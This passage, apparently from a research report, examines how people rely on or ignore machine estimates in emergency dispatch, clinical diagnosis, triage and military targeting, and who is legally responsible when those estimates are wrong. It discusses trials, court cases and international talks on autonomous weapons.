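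Microsoft called the result a preliminary guide that people would have to verify on the ground, so the two counts don't measure how accurate the model was. Measuring that would require a ground survey and two separate figures: the share of collapsed buildings that the model found and the share of its warnings that were right. A single accuracy rate would be as misleading as PAGER's 95%, because most buildings in a city usually stay standing.

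The first figure matters most to a rescue team, because missing a damaged building may lead to deaths, whereas a false warning leads to a wasted trip. Some collapses are also hard to see from above. When the ground floor of an apartment building gives way, the upper floors can drop almost straight down and leave the roof looking intact. A coordinator could use the map to add places to the search list, but removing a street because the map showed no damage there would be dangerous. The image also arrived at least about 17 hours after the earthquake, whereas PAGER estimates take only minutes.

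### Has a forecast misdirected rescuers?

The errors described above show that rescuers could go to the wrong place, but none is a case where they did. One Concern's known mistakes came from simulations. PAGER's estimate for Myanmar may have been too high, but crews cannot use its death forecast to choose which street to search. A forecast that is too high could still draw aid away from another disaster, and one that is too low could delay foreign teams.

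Such harm would be hard to detect afterwards. Suppose a crew spends its first six hours in a district marked on a map as badly damaged, and people die under rubble two miles away. The delay in reaching them might have come from the map, a blocked road or a call from a desperate relative. To identify the cause, investigators would need the kind of detailed record that is missing for Maven. They would also need to know where the crew would have gone without the map, since a fire chief might have chosen the same district anyway.

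## Emergency calls and emergency medicine

In emergency medicine, researchers can test directly whether people follow a computed estimate of harm. They can show a warning to some clinicians, hide it from others, and find out which patients were actually ill. They can also plant errors in a machine's advice and count how many clinicians follow the wrong advice.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

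When somebody's heart stops, the caller may be the only person there to start chest compressions, and the dispatcher has to work out what is wrong from the caller's description. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested machine-learning software that analysed calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service. As *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* explains, a neural network turned the speech into text, and a classifier used the text to estimate the probability of cardiac arrest. The software updated this estimate every second, and if it passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen, with no explanation. Dispatchers were free to ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a physician at once.

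Between September 2018 and December 2019 the software processed 169,049 calls and suspected a cardiac arrest in 5,847 of them. The researchers randomised 5,242 of these calls, showing dispatchers the alert in about half. They excluded false alarms and some other calls, such as those where somebody had already started resuscitation, which left 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the software detected the arrests about 20 seconds before the dispatchers did.

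Yet across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of the confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%.

This is partly because the alerts had little room to help. The trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten without an alert. Even perfect compliance would have raised the recognition rate by only 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. The published counts are compatible with a recognition rate anywhere from about 2 points worse to 7 points better with alerts. Dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 arrests in the alert group and would have missed about 30 at the control group's rate, so the alerts may have helped a little. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on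 the calls without them, which would hide some of the benefit.

The software also raised many false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. It wrongly flagged just 2.6% of the calls that did not involve a cardiac arrest, but those calls outnumbered the cardiac arrests by about 150 to 1.

Dispatchers therefore had reason to trust their own judgement. Counting both groups, they gave 1,519 of the false alarms something less than the full cardiac arrest response, and they failed to recognise 54 real arrests that the software had flagged. Roughly speaking, when a dispatcher did not treat a flagged call as an arrest, the dispatcher was right about 97% of the time. (In about half of these calls the dispatcher never saw the alert.)

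Being right 97% of the time may not be good enough if patients are dying in the other 3% of cases. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have sent about 28 extra emergency responses for each additional cardiac arrest they recognised, and the total number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%. Many services might accept that if an ambulance was still free for the next patient. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. They say they should have trained the dispatchers more, but they also want software with fewer false alarms. It is hard to call the dispatchers' behaviour algorithm aversion without deciding how many unnecessary journeys are acceptable for each additional arrest recognised.

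### A sepsis warning that spread before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the electronic health records company Epic released a model that gave each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. The first version used logistic regression, a statistical method. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an independent test on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan.

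Epic's sepsis model had a measured area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, far below the company's own figure. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, so a coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites the two results that mattered most on the wards: the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Since 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis, these rates imply alerts in nearly one hospitalisation in five, or roughly 7,000 in all.

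Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already suspected an infection. In the Patriot case, a silent transponder similarly counted twice as evidence of a missile.

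Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses machine learning to combine many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, about twice the share for the old one.

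The new version still produces many false alarms. Because it rescores every patient every 15 minutes, it can flag the same person repeatedly. Staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The same score also means different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a nurse who moved between them and kept using the same threshold would badly misjudge patients' risk.

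These studies measured the model's accuracy, not how doctors responded to it. The best-documented deference came from hospitals that installed the first version, often without checking it on their own patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Planting errors in the advice

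A study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues found some of the largest effects. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

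*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The scores are averages over all six cases, so the loss on the three cases with errors was probably about 28 points. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

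The trial had no group working without AI, which makes the result harder to interpret. Some physicians may have failed a case because the bad advice misled them, and others because they didn't get good advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Like most randomised studies of such tools, the trial also used prepared cases rather than live conversations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a test of an AI that made suggestions during the consultation, while physicians were still gathering information, and also reports a sign of over-reliance.

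*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by the group that ran the Pakistani trial, tested a remedy and did not repeat the original comparison. All 72 physicians received six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and three contained errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that averaged the verdicts of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The rating may have made them think harder, or they may simply have deferred to it. If they deferred, the method will fail whenever all the models make the same mistake.

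Citations can make both good and bad advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers, first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers then separated advice that came with a supporting source from advice that did not:

| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
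|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician held firm | 92% | 35% |

The participants judged whether a source supported the answer, so those who already found the advice convincing may have been more likely to say that it did. But the finding is consistent with an earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy in that trial, and that visual explanations did not solve the problem.

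Clinicians have also followed incorrect computer readings when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in a tenth.

Trials that plant errors in AI advice can show only the harm of following it. In a 2026 study of ear images, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with a machine-learning system in 499 of 1,300 assessments and accepted its answer in 79.2% of these. They were right in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted its answer but only 31.7% of those where they rejected it, so rejecting the answer led to most of the errors in these cases. With AI support, clinicians corrected 384 mistakes and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones.

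As in Copenhagen, a model that outperformed its users did not clearly improve their decisions in a 2024 trial of 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

### Deciding who is treated first

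Emergency departments commonly use fixed scales for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, but nurses still have to judge each patient's level. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* gives error rates of 14.5% to 33%. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* reports that nine emergency departments in Shanghai have tried a machine-learning system that recommends a level to the nurse based on the patient's vital signs and complaint. There is little evidence on how such systems affect patients. A 2025 review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, found only six studies.

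Experienced battlefield medics may disagree about whom to treat first even when they agree about the injuries. DARPA (2022), the American military's research agency, chose such decisions for its In the Moment programme because they have no agreed right answer. The programme aims to match an algorithm to how a particular person decides, and then to find out whether that person would delegate the decision to it.

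Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the contractors, explains the method. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, such as the tendency to favour patients who are not to blame for what happened. A simple formula then selects the option whose rating is closest to the medic's own:

choice = the option with the smallest distance between its rating and the medic's rating

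Suppose a thief and the bystander who tried to stop him have similar wounds. Treating the bystander first rates 0.9 on moral merit and treating the thief first rates 0.1 (invented figures). The formula selects the bystander for a medic who rates 0.8 on this attribute and the thief for a medic who rates 0.2. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a test with a similar scenario, in which a model set to weigh moral merit heavily prioritized the person who had tried to stop the thief. The number that decides who is treated first contains no forecast of who will die, so it is not a harm estimate.

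In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The participants trusted an algorithm more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was weak (about 0.22), so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The effect on which algorithm they chose looks much stronger. Participants who delegated chose the matched algorithm over an unmatched one in 85% of forced choices. These choices don't show whether a medic would hand over the decision if free to keep it.

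Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran similar trials in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, which gives no numerical results, participants did not know until afterwards that the "medic" they were assessing was an AI. This is a good way to test whether people trust those who think as they do, but it removes the effect of any aversion to machines, which might be strong when real patients are involved.

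Similarity is also a doubtful reason for trust. One of the programme's attributes is how strongly a medic favours patients from his own unit. A medic with that bias would presumably feel comfortable with an algorithm that shares it, and nobody would then object on behalf of a wounded patient from another unit. Kitware writes that the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cyber security and aims to delegate decisions with no human in the loop.

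### When clinicians follow an estimate and when they ignore it

The Copenhagen dispatchers seem to have largely ignored the AI alerts, while many of the radiologists and physicians followed incorrect AI advice. The dispatchers were talking to the caller and could form their own view from what they heard. The alert was a bare warning on their main screen, and most such warnings were false. The Pakistani physicians could ask for advice when they wanted it and received a diagnosis that they could adopt. The radiologists had just seen the system get ten consecutive cases right. These differences probably explain much of the contrast, though no trial has varied them one at a time.

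Expertise gives some protection against following wrong AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in an earlier study who relied little on AI when judging images in their own specialty.

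Self-reported trust is a poorer guide to whether people will follow a recommendation. The nurses reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug, and most physicians gave those patients more doses, regardless of their views on AI or the system's reliability. A commander who claims to be sceptical of a casualty estimate may therefore be as influenced by it as one who does not.

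Whether clinicians should follow the machine depends on how often it is right when they disagree with it. In Copenhagen, about 3% of the calls that the machine flagged but the dispatcher did not treat as a cardiac arrest were in fact arrests. In the ear study, clinicians who gave up their own diagnosis for the machine's were right about 96% of the time. Deferring to the machine would have sent ambulances on many wasted journeys in Copenhagen but prevented many mistakes in the ear study. A dispatch centre can calculate how often the machine is right in these disagreements by comparing its call records with a register of cardiac arrests, and can tell its staff the result. A military could do the same only if it recorded its officers' own judgements before they saw the machine's estimate and later counted the actual deaths.

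## Legal responsibility for a strike that rests on a machine's estimate

A wrong estimate does not by itself make a strike unlawful. Lawyers judge proportionality by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. If an officer expects two civilian deaths but a bus breaks down beside the target seconds before impact and 20 people die, the attack may still have been lawful. An attack on one sentry that the officer expects to kill 20 civilians is probably unlawful, even if the civilians happen to be away and nobody dies.

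*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a book chapter on AI and the law of war, describes the standard as relatively subjective and says that it gives commanders and soldiers a significant margin in applying the rules. The chapter also argues that AI is changing the law itself. Once most armies use computed estimates, courts may expect a reasonable commander to have one. An officer would then have to justify ignoring a reliable estimate as much as following a bad one.

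The ICRC holds that technical indicators can never replace the legal judgement. It adds that commanders must assess information from all available sources, and that a commander who relies only on one system's output is unlikely to have met that duty. The person who makes the judgement and that person's superiors remain responsible for it, and they cannot transfer that responsibility to a computer program.

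Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that a human's approval of a strike is not a legal assessment if the human knows too little about the situation to make one. She objects mainly to software that produces ready-made targets, and accepts tools that present information for people to weigh. Software that estimates how many people are in a house could be such a tool, provided that the officer then asks whether killing them would be excessive.

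### Can an average count as the expected harm?

Just Security uses the term "statistical proportionality" for the Israeli practice of forecasting civilian harm from an area's evacuation rate instead of from information about the particular building. The dispute is whether such an average can count as the harm a commander expects from one strike.

The best argument for using the average is that the alternative may be worse. In the invented Gaza sector described earlier, 90 houses are empty and ten hold 20 people each, so the average is two per house. Suppose every house has a tunnel entrance under it and planners want to destroy all 100. The average gives the correct total of 200 civilians. An officer who assumed everybody had fled would expect no deaths, and one who assumed nobody had fled would expect 1,000. If the only other option is a hurried guess, a commander who refuses to use the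 average will probably misjudge the harm more badly. Chapa argues in an essay on AI and proportionality that militaries have a moral obligation to improve commanders' predictions whenever they can.

The argument against it starts from the duty of precaution. In the same sector, 100 strikes would kill 200 people, matching the forecast average exactly. If a drone crew looked at each house first and spared the ten that were occupied, the attackers would still destroy 90 tunnel entrances and would kill nobody. Just Security therefore argues that blanket permission to attack without considering information the military could reasonably obtain cannot be lawful.

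A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN's war crimes tribunal concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. Israel's Supreme Court, in a case about targeted killings, similarly required information that the military had "most thoroughly verified". In 2002 an Israeli strike killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehade and 14 bystanders. An Israeli commission later found that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had put enough resources into examining the expected harm.

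The two arguments can be reconciled. An average can be the best available forecast when nobody can feasibly find out more, but anyone who can find out more is still obliged to. The average must also be for the kind of houses that planners choose to strike, not for the whole sector.

### When reliance becomes unreasonable

A commander who knows that a tool has been wrong can no longer accept its estimates without question. Suppose a military counts the dead after 50 strikes and finds three times as many as the tool forecast. If the tool then forecasts five deaths from the next strike, the commander should expect about 15, and recording five would not reflect a reasonable expectation. Just Security argues that Israel breached its duty of precaution by ignoring warnings about its method and failing to check the results. It concedes that no treaty clearly requires a review after each strike.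 The American and Israeli definitions of the duty leave out the treaty phrase "constant care", which the ICRC considers binding on every state.

Available surveillance also matters, since a drone overhead makes it feasible to look. Blank (2025) writes in *The Law of Armed Conflict* that losing its technology in the middle of a war does not reduce an army's duties of proportionality and precaution. An army without drones might have to send a patrol, wait, or give up the strike.

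Lack of time is a good excuse for not checking a target only if the enemy caused it. The Patriot crew had about a minute because they believed a missile was coming at them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use the shortage as an excuse. A headquarters that adopts software to approve 100 strikes a day would therefore still have to take feasible precautions for each one.

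Signs that an estimate is wrong are the clearest reason to stop relying on it, but the person who approves a strike may not know about them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that at least some analysts had noticed that the site had changed, but nobody added this to the main targeting database. An officer who saw only that database might seem reasonable in relying on it. However, the armed forces as a whole had the information and failed to pass it on, which an effective intelligence system should prevent.

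### The guilty mind

Breaking the law of war is not always a crime. Coco's *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (2023) examines the criminal responsibility of someone who approves an attack because they trusted a machine too much. His main example is a drone that misidentifies a civilian car as a military vehicle and sends its operator a request to fire. In one variation, the target is lawful, but the machine has failed to detect civilians nearby, so the proportionality assessment leaves them out.

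Coco concentrates on the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which normally requires intent and knowledge. For the crime of attacking civilians, the accused must have known that the victims were civilians and intended to attack them. An operator who believed a machine that wrongly identified civilians as lawful targets would not have had that knowledge. The crime of causing excessive incidental harm has a higher threshold than the ordinary proportionality rule, because the harm must be "clearly" excessive. The accused must also have known that it would be. Under a footnote in the court's definitions, the accused must personally have judged the harm excessive. Coco thinks an officer affected by automation bias will probably not have done so. The failure to think about proportionality, which critics of these systems fear most, would then protect the officer from conviction.

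Under the ICC statute, an honest mistake about the facts rules out the required knowledge even if the mistake was unreasonable, though a very foolish mistake may lead judges to suspect that the accused is lying. The same reasoning would cover a commander who trusted the machine too little. If a system warned that 20 civilians were in a house and the commander honestly dismissed this as another false alarm, he or she would also have lacked the required knowledge. The prosecution could still use the warning at trial to argue that the commander did know.

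Other courts have accepted less than full knowledge. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, meaning that the accused foresaw the possible result and accepted it. National laws could go further and punish negligence, which covers people who never noticed a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Suppose an estimate shows two civilians, an officer approves the strike, and 20 die, a number that would be clearly excessive for that target. On Coco's analysis, the officer's position under each standard would be roughly this:

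| What the officer believed | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that about 20 people were inside and that killing them would be clearly excessive | Could be guilty | Could be guilty | Could be guilty |
| Suspected that the estimate was badly wrong but approved the strike | Probably not guilty | Could be guilty | Could be guilty |
| Had no doubts, although a reasonable officer would have checked | Not guilty | Not guilty | Could be guilty |
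| Had no doubts and no reason to have any | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The third row describes automation bias most closely, and only a negligence standard covers it. Some lawyers would extend "knowledge" to include wilful blindness, where a person suspects the truth and avoids confirming it. Coco notes that no ICC ruling has adopted this reading, and that even a wilfully blind officer might lack the intent to attack civilians.

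### The officer, the commander and the developer

To convict the approving officer at the ICC, a prosecutor would need evidence that the officer did not believe the estimate. It would be strong evidence if the officer had watched video of a family entering the house, or if a colleague had messaged the officer that the street was full. A record that the officer spent 20 seconds on the approval would be much weaker evidence, because an officer who sincerely trusted the estimate might also approve the strike that quickly. The 20 seconds would matter more in a country that punishes negligence, but the officer could reply that the unit had ordered quick approvals and that the tool had a good track record.

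The commander who set the procedure may also be hard to convict. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Coco points out that this normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the approving officer lacked the guilty mind, there is no crime for the commander to have prevented. Buchan and Tsagourias propose that a forbidden act should be enough, even if the person or machine that carried it out was not culpable, but Coco says no case law supports their view so far.

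A prosecutor could instead accuse the commander directly. The ICC statute covers a person who commits a crime through somebody else, even if that person is innocent. A general who knew that a house was full and gave a trusting officer a false estimate could be guilty on this basis. A general who knew only that the tool was often wrong would be much harder to convict. If the estimate is disastrously low in 5% of strikes, the risk in any single strike is far below the near certainty that ICC judges have required. Over 100 strikes, the chance of at least one disaster is above 99%, but the general cannot know which strike it will be. The statute defines the crime in terms of "an attack", and it is unclear whether a court would treat all 100 strikes as one attack.

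The developer is the least likely of the three to be convicted. A developer who deliberately programs unlawful targeting criteria into a machine, an example Coco gives, could be committing a crime. But under the ICC statute, a person who only assists must have acted for the purpose of making the crime easier to commit. A programmer who forgot that small children don't carry phones had no such purpose, and neither did a company that exaggerated its product's accuracy to win a contract.

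Victims can try to sue the developer. Relatives of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the American government and several companies that had helped build Aegis, but a U.S. federal appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The court reasoned that in combat, neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to the people the military fires at.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

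Many lawyers worry about a responsibility gap, in which somebody could have prevented the deaths but no defendant had the state of mind that the crime requires. The ICRC insists that humans remain responsible, but acknowledges that decision support systems may make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible.

The argument for holding people responsible is that people made all the decisions that led to the deaths. Somebody bought the tool, decided how much testing it needed and ordered officers to rely on it. Whoever gave that order is answerable for it, whatever the officer at the screen believed. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research organisation CIGI, likewise argues that accountability begins long before a commander authorises a strike. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues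 that precautions must apply at every stage, and that some necessary precautions are outside the operator's control.

This reply is convincing about who had the duty but less so about who could go to prison. Adopting an untested tool is not in itself a crime under the ICC statute. A country can punish it under its own law, and American military courts, for example, can convict an officer of negligent dereliction of duty. But that would normally require the armed forces to prosecute one of their own senior officers for a procedure that other senior officers had approved.

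The gap also existed before AI. If a trusted informant wrongly says that a house is empty, the officer who believes him lacks knowledge in the same way. Software makes the problem larger because one bad formula can affect hundreds of strikes, and every officer involved can honestly say that they trusted it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, add that systems that supposedly only assist people may limit or even exclude human involvement in legally important decisions. As this happens more, it makes less sense to look for guilt only in the last person to approve the strike.

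Coco suggests that legislators consider creating a crime of negligence, or even one that requires no guilty mind, with lighter sentences than intentional crimes carry. He hopes this would encourage operators to take more care. Some early studies found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their decisions, though other researchers dispute this. He leaves open whether such a crime would be fair to individuals. It could be especially unfair to a junior officer whose superiors allowed 20 seconds for each approval.

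### What courts and inquiries have decided

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so it can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Dutch courts have dealt with two such claims, neither involving AI. Quell's *Court rules Dutch state liable for 2007 Afghan bombing* reports that in one, judges ordered the Netherlands to compensate survivors of an attack on a residential compound that killed about 20 civilians. The defence ministry had argued that Taliban fighters were using the buildings, but the court found that the attack violated the law of war. The survivors won even though no officer had been convicted of a crime.

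The other claim bears more directly on harm estimates. In 2015 Dutch forces bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, killing at least 70 people by one count and at least 85 by another. The Nuhanovic Foundation says the claimants want the state held liable for failing to assess the risk to civilians thoroughly and reduce it as far as possible. The state relied on a collateral damage estimate. According to PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, the state said the estimate had shown a very small risk of damage, and only to one neighbouring building. The state also said it could not produce the supporting documents because most of them contained classified information held by the United States.

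According to PAX, a campaign group that favours the claimants, the court told the state in a preliminary ruling that it must provide information to support its claim to have acted lawfully. That principle matters for any computed estimate. The claimants' lawyers argued that the military could have foreseen a large secondary explosion at a bomb factory. The published American method ignores secondary explosions. If the Hawija estimate also ignored them, its low result was not evidence that this danger was small. A judge could find out whether it did only by seeing how the estimate was made.

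The court assigned other judges to decide whether the state could withhold the documents. In June 2026 the defence ministry still maintained that the strike was lawful and the Netherlands was not liable, according to Dagelijkse Standaard's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026). The minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, refused to compensate individuals, partly because doing so might set a precedent. The ministry was paying voluntary compensation to the community, and her predecessor had apologised in Hawija earlier that year.

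A Dutch internal investigation of another coalition strike shows that officers can follow procedure and still use a bad estimate. A separate Just Security article reports that American planners had estimated the collateral damage seven weeks before the attack. By the time of the attack, the Islamic State members appeared to have left, and two families were moving out of the building to escape nearby bombing. Nobody in the building survived. The investigation found that the coalition allowed a gap that long between updating the intelligence and striking. An officer who followed that rule would have a good defence, so the harder questions concern whoever decided that an estimate that old was acceptable.

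The UN mission's finding on Minab goes further than the Dutch rulings because it accuses the United States of a war crime. It is not a conviction, but it could later serve as evidence in international courts, according to Hindustan Times. A White House spokeswoman dismissed it, saying that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In May the head of Central Command promised Congress transparency about the Pentagon's own inquiry, but the Los Angeles Times reported in September that it was unclear how much the public would see.

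None of these proceedings has settled whether an officer may rely on a machine's casualty estimate. The mistake at Minab concerned what the building was, not how many civilians a strike would kill. The Pentagon's report could still provide the kind of evidence a prosecutor would need, such as who had seen signs of a school, who expected Maven to find such errors, and who had told them it would.

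## Rules and procedures proposed to keep human judgement accountable

Prosecution comes only after people have died, and at the ICC it would probably fail against an officer who honestly believed a wrong estimate. Governments, campaigners and researchers have therefore proposed rules that apply before somebody approves a strike or sends an ambulance. Most of the diplomacy concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. However, harm estimates usually reach people through decision support systems, and a rule about autonomous weapons may not affect an officer who formally approves every strike but hardly looks at the evidence.

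| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires about reliance on machines | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Nobody in law; more than 50 states endorse it | Training to reduce automation bias | Yes |
| Geneva text on autonomous weapons (September 2026) | Nobody in law | Control and human judgement sufficient to comply with the law of war | No |
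| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The US military | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Only as part of a weapon |
| US joint targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Guides US military planners | Caution about depending on AI output without human oversight | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk civilian AI in the EU | Design that lets users stay aware of automation bias and override the output | Yes, but not for military use |

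The United States launched the Political Declaration in February 2023. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, judge its output in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree to test each system for its intended uses and keep documentation that their own defence staff can audit.

No outside body checks whether states keep these commitments, and an army could claim to have met the training commitment with a one-hour slide presentation. Even serious training doesn't fully protect against faulty recommendations, which lowered physicians' scores in the Pakistani trial although all of them had taken a course on AI. They might have done worse without the course. Human Rights Watch objects that declarations of this kind use "responsibility" in an abstract way that can obscure states' existing duties under international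 law.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons liable to injure people excessively or indiscriminately. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript of a preparatory meeting, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal sessions between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. They adopted a non-binding text by consensus overnight on 4–5 September 2026.

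According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the last day how the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition covers a drone that searches a district for any tank, with software selecting which one to attack, but not a missile fired at a tank formation that soldiers have picked out. Lavender and Maven therefore fall outside it, because they give people lists of targets and a person then orders a separate weapon to strike.

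The draft that the CCW Group of Governmental Experts took into its last session was stricter than the text it adopted. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says the draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and required states to test them in realistic and varied conditions. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all four qualities, along with references to design, development and ethics. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

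The deletion most relevant to deference concerned human review. The United States and Russia removed a duty for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the Indian news agency IANS's summary of a Washington Post report. The Post cited documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. Another summary of the same report, Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, says the duty covered only "certain" targets. Even a duty covering all AI-identified targets might not have applied to a tool like Lavender, because the whole text concerns autonomous weapons.

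Some states objected on practical grounds to requiring human involvement throughout an attack. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another unofficial transcript, Singapore's delegate said that incoming threats can reach an air-defence system within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Israel's delegate preferred "control and human judgment" to "human judgment and control" because some people might read the older wording as requiring continuous supervision. In reply to a similar worry, the ICRC's delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

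The central question is whether a judgement made at launch can cover a target that the weapon finds later. *Target Selection by Machines*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, argues that a person who selects the target can fully meet the legal duty to verify it before launching the weapon. If software will select the target, nobody can fully meet that duty when switching the system on. An officer can confirm at noon that a district contains enemy trucks, but not that the truck a drone attacks at three o'clock will be one of them.

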